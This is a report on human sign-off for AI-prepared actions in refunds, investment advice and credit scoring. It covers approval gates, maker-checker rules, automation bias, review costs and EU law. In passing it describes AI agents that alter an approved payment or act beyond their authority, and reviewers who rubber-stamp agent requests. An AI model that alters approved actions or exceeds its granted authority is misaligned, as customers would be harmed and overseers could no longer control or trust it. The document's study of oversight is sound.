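# AI that prepares and people who approve: human sign-off on consequential actions in financial and concierge services

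## How an approval step works and what it costs

An approval step, also called an approval gate, is a point at which software stops until an authorised person says yes or no. Banks, insurers, advice firms and concierge services (companies that book travel, tables and tickets for their clients) use these steps before an AI system takes a consequential action, meaning one that moves money, changes what a customer is entitled to, or is hard to undo. The AI gathers facts, drafts a reply or recommends a decision. A human reviewer then approves, changes or rejects the proposal. Changing or rejecting it is called an override.

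Approval steps are attractive because software does the slow reading and a named person still answers for the outcome. But how carefully that person checks varies widely. The same recorded approval can mean that a reviewer spent ten minutes reading the original documents, or that they cleared forty proposals in a morning without opening any documents.

### One refund, from request to payment

In an invented case, a customer tells her bank that a hotel charged her card $240 twice, and she wants one charge refunded. An AI system gathers her message, the card statement, the hotel's entries and the bank's refund policy into a file. It summarizes the file in a paragraph and recommends refunding $240 to the card. The case waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it and presses "approve". Payment software then sends the money, and the system stores an audit trail, a lasting record of what the AI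 proposed, who approved it and what the software did.

Now suppose the hotel had already reversed the second charge, but the reversal appears only on the next month's statement, which the AI never fetched. Everything in the summary is true, and the recommendation follows from it. A reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to object, so the bank pays a customer who already has her money back. The AI made the mistake while gathering facts, and the reviewer can catch it only by checking records beyond the summary.

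The audit trail has to record more than the decision. In a lending example from Han (2026), *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. For the refund, a useful record would include the documents the AI read, the model version, and what was on the reviewer's screen when she decided.

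Han separates four levels of authority: the AI assists, recommends, acts with approval, or acts autonomously. An AI that only assists gives the reviewer a summary, and she works out whether the bank owes anything. An AI that recommends puts "refund $240" at the top of the screen, but a person still enters the payment. An AI that acts with approval also prepares the payment, and the reviewer clicks to release it. An AI that acts autonomously makes the payment itself, and staff find out only if they read a report afterwards. Software that plans and carries out several steps with tools is called an AI agent.

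The same model can be used at all four levels, but a person has to think through less of the decision at each successive level. Even the modest arrangement is less safe than it looks, because the summary determines what the reviewer thinks about, and she would miss the reversal there too.

Firms can also mix the levels. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software engineers build around language models, describes three common patterns: approval before the action, inspection after it, and escalation, where the agent runs alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. Escalation depends on routing, which means sorting cases so that software handles some and people handle the others. Someone has to choose the criteria for routing, and that choice determines which customers get a human being.

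### What makes an action consequential

An action's monetary value is a poor test on its own of whether the action needs approval. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report that Estrada (2025) cites in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*. Citi did not confirm the amount. The entry was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, and the bank reversed it within hours. Citi said other controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

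In August 2020, Citibank wired money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank wanted about $500 million back, but the lenders kept it. Citibank won only on appeal, as *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reported, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) dates the settlements with all ten lenders to December 2022. The sum was some 160,000 times smaller than in the previous case, but it caused more than two years of litigation because the money had left the bank. Whether a payment can be reversed therefore deserves at least as much weight as its size.

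It also matters who bears the loss. If the bank wrongly pays the $240, it loses money and has good reason to notice, but if it wrongly refuses, the customer bears the loss and may not pursue it. A firm that requires approval only for outgoing money protects itself but not her. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that the error rate for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, counts both kinds of mistake by adding underpayments to overpayments.

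The remaining test is the effect on a customer's rights, which a dollar threshold will miss when no money moves. Refusing a $15 refund moves no money, but it takes something away from the customer if the bank's terms entitle her to it. Lending is a stronger case, because a lender that declines an application must explain why, and Han worries that the lender may no longer be able to.

Zhou and colleagues mention irreversible operations, sensitive data and an AI confidence score below some threshold as typical triggers for escalation. The confidence score concerns how likely a mistake is, while the four tests above concern how much damage it would do. An irreversible payment therefore still needs a person's approval even when the agent's confidence score is high.

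### The maker-checker rule

Banks had approval steps long before they had AI. Under the maker-checker rule, whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, Citi's explanation for business customers, Kayhan (2024) writes that a second person can stop scams that fooled the first, payments by a thief with stolen login details, typing errors, and fraud by the employee who prepared the payment. The rule is one way banks divide duties among staff, which is part of the internal controls that supervisors expect. The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which was sent to bank supervisors worldwide, is still marked "current".

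When AI is added to the process, the software becomes the maker and a person becomes the checker. A human maker prepares a few dozen payments a day, while an AI can prepare thousands, and the checker has no extra time to review them. The AI also usually writes the briefing that the checker reads, so the checker's evidence now comes from the maker. Broad permissions make these problems worse. The payments news site PYMNTS warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes decades of separated duties at once.

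The $81 trillion entry shows that the rule can fail. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee found it 90 minutes after posting, because the bank's account balances looked wrong. That employee was looking at different information, which seems to have mattered more than having another person check the same entry.

### Approval of exactly this payment

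Suppose the reviewer approves a $240 refund to the customer's card. Before the money goes out, a bug, an intruder, or an agent that tries to correct a detail while finishing the job could change the amount to $2,400 or redirect the refund to another account. The audit trail would still show an approved refund. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are therefore moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

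European law has long required such a lock on customers' online payments. Article 5 of the EU's payment-security rules, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The European Banking Authority traces the requirement to the EU's second payment services directive. Barclaycard's *Dynamic linking* explains that without the link, a fraudster could turn a £100 payment into £1,000 and send it to somebody else.

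Article 5 protects payers and does not govern bank staff who approve refunds. A bank can build the same mechanism for them, however:

1. When the reviewer approves, the approval system computes a code from the case number, the amount and the destination account.
2. The payment system, which the AI cannot alter, computes the code again from the instruction it receives.
3. If the two codes differ, it does not pay.

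The code should work only once, and it should expire, since the hotel may reverse its charge between the approval and the payment.

For a batch of payments, Article 5 ties the code to the total and to the list of payees. Read literally, this would let someone swap the amounts of a $24 refund and a $240 refund in the same batch, because neither the total nor the list would change. A refund desk that approves in batches would do better to tie the code to each payee's amount.

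Binding each approval to a single transaction requires someone to be there to approve it. The alternative is a mandate, a recorded permission that sets what an agent may buy or pay, for how much and to whom. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a payment protocol that offers both. The customer approves a specific shopping cart when she is present, and the agent acts under a bounded general permission when she is not.

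### What the reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that must be met for human oversight to work. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act on it, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

She needs information from outside the AI's summary. In a checklist for people who approve payments, Wells Fargo advises them never to assume that the initiator examined the details, and to verify any change through a different channel. Here, a different channel means a link to the card statements themselves, including the latest one, rather than asking the AI whether it is sure.

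The approver needs enough time to open that link, the competence to know that hotel reversals often arrive a month late, and the authority to stop the payment on her own judgement. She also must not be penalised for refusing. If her target is twenty cases an hour, she has three minutes for each. If every refusal also requires a form that takes nine minutes to fill in, each one puts her three cases behind, and she will learn to approve. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the factors that undermine oversight. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which a firm makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This can happen even where the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

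### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine, and it cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort. Rubber-stamping is the routine approval of proposals without examining them. The two often occur together but have different remedies. Training or a better screen may reduce automation bias, which can affect even a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time. But a reviewer who distrusts the AI may still rubber-stamp its proposals because the queue is too long, which training can't fix.

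Relying on the AI can be rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs minutes of checking against the cost of the errors that get through. If she judges the AI's error rate correctly, she will check less as the AI improves. In the model, the share of errors getting through therefore stays the same, and the improvement only saves time, until the AI is good enough to need no checking at all. A reviewer who trusts the AI too much is faster still, but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI model in the reviewer's role. When told that the drafting AI made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewing model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of documents instead of none. People may behave differently, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to software.

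Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from approval rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. That may be what is happening, but if 98 of 100 proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, only two percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. The catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, is more informative, but to measure it a firm has to plant errors or audit a sample of approved cases.

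### What 10,000 refunds cost to check

This invented example shows what a firm gains by adding reviewers. An AI proposes 10,000 refunds in a month, and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Checking each refund takes 3 minutes. The firm can review all of them or use a risk score to pick the 1,000 riskiest, which contain 70% of the errors.

| Policy | Staff hours | Wrong refunds stopped | Wrong refunds paid |
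|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review all 10,000, catch rate 60% | 500 | 120 | 80 |
| Review riskiest 1,000, catch rate 80% | 50 | 112 | 88 |
| Review riskiest 1,000, catch rate 60% | 50 | 84 | 116 |

The selected pile contains 140 errors, and the pile nobody reviews contains 60. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the selected pile, they miss 28, so 88 get through in total. This gives nearly the same protection for a tenth of the work. If reviewers catch only 60%, they miss 56, and the total rises to 116.

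Whether the other 450 hours are worthwhile depends on how much an error costs. If the catch rate stays at 60%, those hours stop 36 more errors, or one for every 12.5 hours. At $40 an hour, the labour cost that Chohlas-Wood uses for benefit reviewers, stopping each error costs $500. That is too much to prevent a mistaken $240 refund but well worth paying to prevent a mistaken $5,000 transfer.

A reviewer can catch a larger share of the errors in the small pile because she stays more alert when one refund in seven is wrong than when one in fifty is. She also knows where to look if each risk score comes with the reasons for it. Without such help, she needs more time per case to catch a larger share. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If a reviewer finds 60% of errors in 3 minutes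 per case, κ is about 3.3 minutes, and finding 80% takes about 5.3 minutes per case. Total review time then rises from 50 hours to 88, still far below 500.

Reviewers may catch less than the 60% assumed in the example. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked to approve an agent's actions one by one let through 40% of those that went too far, which matches the example. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The software blog Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's tests second-hand, puts the catch rate for dangerous commands at 13.6%, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a catch rate of 30%, the firm in the example would still spend 500 hours on review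 and pay 140 wrong refunds.

The risk score may also be less accurate than the example assumes. If it selected cases no better than chance, the 1,000 selected cases would contain 20 errors, and the firm would pay 184 wrong refunds even if reviewers caught 80% of those errors. The example treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that reviewers never block a correct refund. It covers only refunds that the AI proposed to pay, so the table leaves out customers whom the AI wrongly turned down.

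Chohlas-Wood ran a larger calculation of this kind on real SNAP cases, assuming that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check one part of a case and succeeds half the time, or takes 5 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time when an AI has flagged a specific discrepancy. On those assumptions, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much, at the median, as combining the score with AI flags. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the federal error threshold, the combination brought 26 below it. AI flags alone brought only 19 below it, because an AI cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The calculation does not include the effect of the extra check on people waiting for their money, who in the refund example are mostly the 9,800 customers with a correct claim.

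A firm that reviews only the risky cases also has to know that the rest are safe. In the example, 0.67% of the other 9,000 refunds are wrong. Lijo calculates that checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85%, if finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600. The error rate in the 9,000 is just below that threshold, but the firm doesn't know this. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, it would need to audit 352 cases in a row without finding an error, and a group of refunds like this one would pass that test only about one time in ten. In practice, the firm would need a larger sample, and a new one whenever the AI changes.

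## Investment advice: AI drafts and the adviser signs

Morgan Stanley, the US bank, has offered its advisers AI summaries of client meetings since 2024. While a bank employee who approves a refund can open the card statement, an adviser who approves a meeting summary can check it only against memory or a recording, which takes as long to replay as the meeting took.

### From the meeting to the email

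Morgan Stanley began with a search tool, the AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant, which it rolled out fully in September 2023. The chatbot answers advisers' questions from the firm's own research and procedures. OpenAI, the supplier, says in *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* that the library holds 100,000 documents. Before launch, advisers and engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The Assistant takes no action for the client, and the adviser decides what to pass on, as call-centre staff do when they see suggested answers on their screens.

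Debrief, the second tool, produces something that leaves the building. Morgan Stanley (2024) announced it in June of that year, and Celent's *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management* (2025), a research firm's write-up for an award, lists the adviser's clicks. Together with OpenAI's account, they give this sequence:

1. The client consents. Without her consent, somebody takes notes by hand.
2. Zoom records the meeting, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into text.
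3. A language model (GPT-4 at launch) writes meeting notes, a list of action items and a draft email to the client.
4. The adviser receives a link to the notes, and reads and edits them.
5. He clicks once to create tasks for himself or his staff and again to prepare the email, which he edits and sends.
6. The software saves a note in Salesforce, the database that holds the firm's client records.

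The email goes out only when the adviser sends it, so it has a real approval step. The saved note seems to have a weaker one, even though the firm will rely on the note for much longer than the email. In Celent's workflow, the adviser edits the note "if needed", and OpenAI describes the notes as going into the client records automatically.

### Half an hour per meeting

All the figures on use and time saved come from Morgan Stanley or its supplier, OpenAI. By June 2024, 98% of adviser teams had adopted the Assistant, a figure based on teams rather than people. OpenAI also says that "access to documents" rose from 20% to 80%, but doesn't explain what the percentages measure.

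The best-known figure for Debrief is 30 minutes saved per meeting. In 2024 this was an estimate by one adviser in the pilot, Don Whitehead of Houston. A year later Celent printed it as an average for a one-hour meeting, attributing it to Morgan Stanley. HR Grapevine (2024) multiplied it by the roughly 1 million Zoom calls the firm's advisers hold each year to get 500,000 hours.

That total is less impressive when divided among the 15,000 advisers with access. The average adviser holds about 67 Zoom calls a year and would save 33 hours, or about 40 minutes a week, if every client consented. Whitehead, who has four to six meetings a day, may save far more.

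In May 2026, *The AI-agent era in financial services is just beginning* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) still described Debrief much as Morgan Stanley had at launch. The bank's newer plans are for AI agents. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that the bank would soon test assistants that talk to clients at any hour, and that its next agents would send advisers unprompted reminders and recommendations. Koren Maranca, who heads AI for the wealth business, promised that humans would oversee the agents at all times and that agents would not make portfolio decisions on their own. In June, Morgan Stanley executive Vince Lumia had suggested that AI may let advisers triple their client loads (Shaw, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*). Forty minutes a week is not enough for that, so he presumably expects AI to take over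 much more of the job than note-taking.

So far, the time saved has mostly not gone to clients. *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short* (Almazora, 2026) describes a Morningstar survey of 501 US advisers. Eighty percent use AI, and 48% say it has made them significantly or moderately more efficient. But client-facing work has risen only from 51% of their week in 2024 to 53%, because paperwork and client demands have grown too. Only 18% rate AI as highly reliable for investment recommendations, so drafting is the use most of them are comfortable with.

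The evidence on service quality is thinner. A Morgan Stanley executive quoted by OpenAI says that follow-ups that used to take days now take hours, which clients presumably prefer. OpenAI also reports that the bank tested whether Debrief captured critical action items from various kinds of meetings without introducing errors, but does not give an error rate.

### What the adviser answers for

The adviser usually signs by clicking "send", but that click carries legal duties. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a US broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in her best interest, a stricter standard than the older suitability standard. He must consider her age, goals, risk tolerance and liquidity needs, meaning how soon she will want the money in cash. Investment advisers registered under a separate law owe their clients a fiduciary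 duty. The Commission's examiners plan new reviews of brokers' compliance with the best-interest rule (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

A meeting summary that recommends nothing does not trigger the best-interest rule, but the next recommendation does, and it will rest partly on the client record. A mistake the adviser approves in the summary can therefore lead to bad advice months later.

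The firm is also accountable. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system that suits its business. Under FINRA's communications rule, a message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. A qualified supervisor must generally approve anything that goes to more people than that. The adviser is therefore normally the only person who has to approve a Debrief email to one client.

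FINRA's latest guidance on AI does not change this arrangement. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the annual oversight report it released in December 2025, states that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the section covers the risks of AI agents for the first time. *GenAI* suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used, and having people check outputs regularly for errors and bias. For agents, it suggests that firms consider where a human should be in the loop, and it lists agents that act without human approval, or beyond their authority, among the risks. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 follow-up by a FINRA executive, describes the kinds of agent that firms are exploring, including some that execute trades, and states that it creates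 no new requirements.

Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported in August that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

Record-keeping is unsettled too. A broker must keep the email that the adviser sends, but may or may not have to keep the AI's prompts and outputs. Duane Morris' *Compliance Insights For Broker-Dealers In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes this as one of the questions that firms have to confront by themselves. The answer matters for any approval step because the difference between the draft and the sent version is the best evidence that the adviser edited the draft.

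### What a summary leaves out

FINRA reports that summarising and extracting information is the most common use of generative AI among its member firms. It describes one accuracy problem, hallucination, in which a model presents false or misleading information as fact. It does not mention omission, although its list of risks is open-ended. Morgan Stanley warns of "incompleteness" in its disclaimer and tells users to verify every output.

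Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Forty minutes into a review of her retirement savings, a client might mention that her mother may need a care home next spring and that she might have to find $60,000, before the conversation moves on to bond funds. Debrief's notes might correctly record her retirement date, her questions about bonds and a promise to send her a fund comparison, but leave out the care home. Because nobody had promised to do anything about it, the summary would still pass a test of whether the software captures action items.

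The adviser was at the meeting and could add the missing remark. A wrong retirement date would be on the screen, where he might notice that it conflicts with what he remembers. But to notice the missing $60,000, he has to recall it unprompted, perhaps after four other meetings that day. A fluent, accurate page makes him less likely to try. The doctors mentioned earlier missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, even with the text in front of them.

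People also leave things out of their notes. Jeff McMillan, then Morgan Stanley's head of AI, told CNBC that Debrief takes better notes than the average human, and he may well be right. But an adviser who writes his own notes has to think back over the meeting. With Debrief he starts from finished notes, so he uses his memory less, even though it is now the main safeguard.

A supervisor who was not at the meeting is much worse placed than the adviser to check the summary. He can compare a figure in the notes with the account records and spot an unsuitable product, but nothing in the notes or the email suggests that anybody mentioned a care home. Suppose that 100 summaries each contain one wrong figure, another 100 each omit one important remark, and advisers catch 60 of each. If the supervisor reads all the paperwork and catches 60% of the remaining wrong figures, the two reviews together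 catch 84. The total for omissions stays at 60. If he also plays back a random 5% of the recordings and catches every omission in them, that total rises to 62. Playing back recordings is still worthwhile, mainly because it shows the firm how often its summaries leave something out.

Besides the adviser, only the client knows what she said, and she probably cares more about the care home than anyone. If the email asks her what is missing, she may well tell him. This safeguard takes little effort, but it works only if the adviser also corrects the Salesforce note, which she never sees. Before opening the draft, he could also write down the two or three things that mattered most.

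If a remark is left out of the client record, agents working from that record can make a trade that doesn't take it into account. At the Swiss bank UBS, according to Almazora's July article, agents gather information from meetings, accounts and emails and send advisers thousands of alerts a day, such as a notice that a client's annuity is about to mature and needs reinvesting. Once the adviser approves a transaction, the agents can execute the trade or transfer the money. (Banks are warier of agents that customers bring themselves, and The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* names Citigroup and Bank of America among those restricting them.) If our client's annuity matured in October at a firm with such agents, the alert might propose locking the money up for five years. Seven months after the meeting, the adviser would know little more than the supervisor did, and even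 less if he had three times as many clients.

### What a human adviser adds

The best evidence on what clients get from a human adviser comes from a service where software chose the investments. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studied a large US service from 2014 to 2018, before language models reached the industry. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. An algorithm drew up each client's financial plan and portfolio. A human adviser then explained the plan, completed the sign-up and stayed in touch.

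The service matched each new client with an adviser who was free for the first call, so the pairings were largely random. The researchers scored each adviser by the share of their other clients who stayed, then compared the clients of the top and bottom halves. After one year, 96.2% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, against 95.5% of the rest. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%. High-retention advisers made the most difference after a portfolio had lost money. They had met their clients more often in normal times, while the others increased contact only after returns had turned bad, which was too late. This suggests that advisers could use the half-hours Debrief saves to meet clients more often in normal times.

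The same advisers made no significant difference to clients' portfolios or returns. But the researchers estimate from clients' behaviour that clients valued having a high-retention adviser instead of a low-retention one at 9.6% of their initial wealth, or about $73,000 on an average-sized account. That figure depends on the researchers' model. Most of the value comes from the continuing benefit of being in the service with that adviser, and a smaller part comes from greater confidence in the algorithm.

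The study does not show whether a human adviser persuades more people to sign up, because everyone had to meet one to join. The closest evidence is that advisers with high and low client retention took on new clients at similar rates. The requirement also meant there was no group without an adviser, so the results compare better advisers with worse ones. The clients were unusual, with an average age of 64 and $758,378 invested. In addition, Greig worked for Vanguard.

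*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at a German savings bank in which some customers got investment advice from an AI alone and others got it from an AI with a banker as gatekeeper. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, reports that the bankers did not necessarily make good advice worse by overriding it. It also reports that customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, because they felt more comfortable with the decision. This helps a bank whose AI gives sound advice. But if the AI had left out the care home, the banker's presence would make the client more likely to follow the wrong advice.

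Other experiments find a weaker preference for people, or none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no difference in how much participants trusted a human or a software adviser, or in how much they invested, although they rated the human slightly more dependable. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, to another participant or to nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. The human advisers were amateurs and the decision was about a donation, so the result is weak evidence of how a client would treat advice from an adviser she has known for ten years.

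Evidence that the person improves the advice itself is harder to find. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes a service in which investors received alerts from software and decided whether to rebalance their portfolios. Those who rebalanced usually followed the software's proposal, and full automation earned only slightly higher returns than leaving the decision to investors.

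Professional advisers also have their own biases. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked advisers and language models to recommend portfolios for described clients, and found that the advisers had a strong tendency to recommend portfolios like their own, though this weakened with age and experience. An adviser who changes an AI's proposal may be using something he knows about the client, or he may be steering her towards a portfolio like his own. Counting overrides doesn't distinguish these cases, so a firm also has to ask advisers for their reasons and check them against what the client said.

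## Credit decisions: lending staff review a machine's score

A lender can judge overrides better than an advice firm can, because it sees whether borrowers repay. It eventually learns whether a loan officer was right to approve an applicant whom the machine would have refused, but it usually doesn't find out whether he was right to refuse one whom the machine would have approved.

The machine typically produces a credit score, which estimates how likely an applicant is to repay based on how similar people behaved in the past. At many lenders, an employee still makes the formal decision. In Europe, how the law applies depends partly on how much the employee actually decides.

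### When the score is the decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not tell her which facts it had counted or how heavily. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

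Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

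The CJEU held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision by producing a credit score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score, even though somebody at the bank has the last word. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

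The judges also saw a gap that companies could exploit. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one. The Wiesbaden judges had already doubted that it does, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their production.

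The finding about banks' behaviour matters most to anyone designing an approval step. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. The same score might fall outside Article 22 at a lender whose staff often depart from it. Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 700. The first resembles the banks in OQ's case and the second probably doesn't, but the court named no percentage, so a bank that refuses 900 can't be sure. How often staff override the score has become legal evidence, but it isn't very good evidence of judgement, because a bank could raise its override rate by approving every tenth low scorer without reading the file.

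In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach the result. The court said that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The UK changed its law that year, and a decision there now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A clerk confirming every score would presumably not count as meaningful involvement, regardless of who calculated the score.

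### Article 14 and the assumption behind it

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so Article 14 requires human oversight of it, though lawmakers have postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027. The article's aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). For a loan applicant, the obvious risk is discrimination.

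The Act also requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. But the provider has little influence over how many cases a bank expects its staff to clear in an hour.

Green (2022), whom Kandikatla and Radeljić also quote, makes the harsher objection that people cannot perform the oversight such rules demand, and that the rules therefore end up legitimising faulty algorithms. He was writing about governments, and wanted institutions to replace individuals in the main oversight role. His objection applies equally to laws that let only clinicians issue insurance refusals.

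How much an overseer must achieve is debatable. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails. At the second, the person also detects individual errors. At the third, which they call synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Article 14 makes little sense for credit scoring unless overseers reach at least the second level, and researchers can test whether loan officers are able to.

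### Fair and discriminatory advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran such a test at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play borrowers. Each borrower received a stake worth €4.30, which tripled, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The borrowers also added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job.

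The researchers used the results to train two AI models for each task. The "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals then chose between these applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI's advice and 477 had the generic AI's. Bankers earned more if an applicant they picked sent back more money. The researchers warned everyone in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

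The professionals followed the fair AI's advice as often as the generic AI's, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence still changed which applicants they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

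Before the task, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians said they preferred Italians. Participants who stated a preference for one gender or nationality also favored that group in their choices, and neither AI made this tendency stronger or weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, but that advantage is partly artificial because the researchers had trained the models on the same people being judged.

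In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals talked about their real jobs. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that they rarely found out how decisions had turned out, which makes it hard for a loan officer to learn which overrides were wise.

The European Commission (2025), summarising the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this, but the experiment's design made it hard for the professionals to do better. The researchers deliberately restricted the AI to facts that the professionals could also see, so professionals who overrode the generic AI had no extra information about the applicant. They could only weigh the same six facts differently, and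 personal taste was an easy reason to do so. In the interviews, the professionals said their strength was judging an applicant's particular circumstances, which the experiment gave them no way to do.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of 58,765 vacancies at the Danish recruitment site Jobindex. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. An AI first offers them a list of candidates, which they can ignore. Recruiters working without the list treated men and women more equally than the AI did. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for more people themselves.

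The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, whereas the screen in the Commission's experiment showed gender next to the generic AI's grade for it. A lender could hide gender from its reviewers too, but they would then be unable to notice if the model was marking women down, so somebody else would have to check the totals by gender.

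### The slider

Discretion did better in an experiment with suppliers who knew their borrowers. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a platform for suppliers that deliver goods before being paid and so, in effect, lend to their customers. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a business customer will pay on time and converts the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line, the most that the supplier should let that customer owe. Before the experiment, many suppliers' internal controls limited how far staff could depart from the recommendation.

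On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got a slider on the customer's page. It started at the machine's figure, and staff could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the machine's figure, and neither group knew about the experiment.

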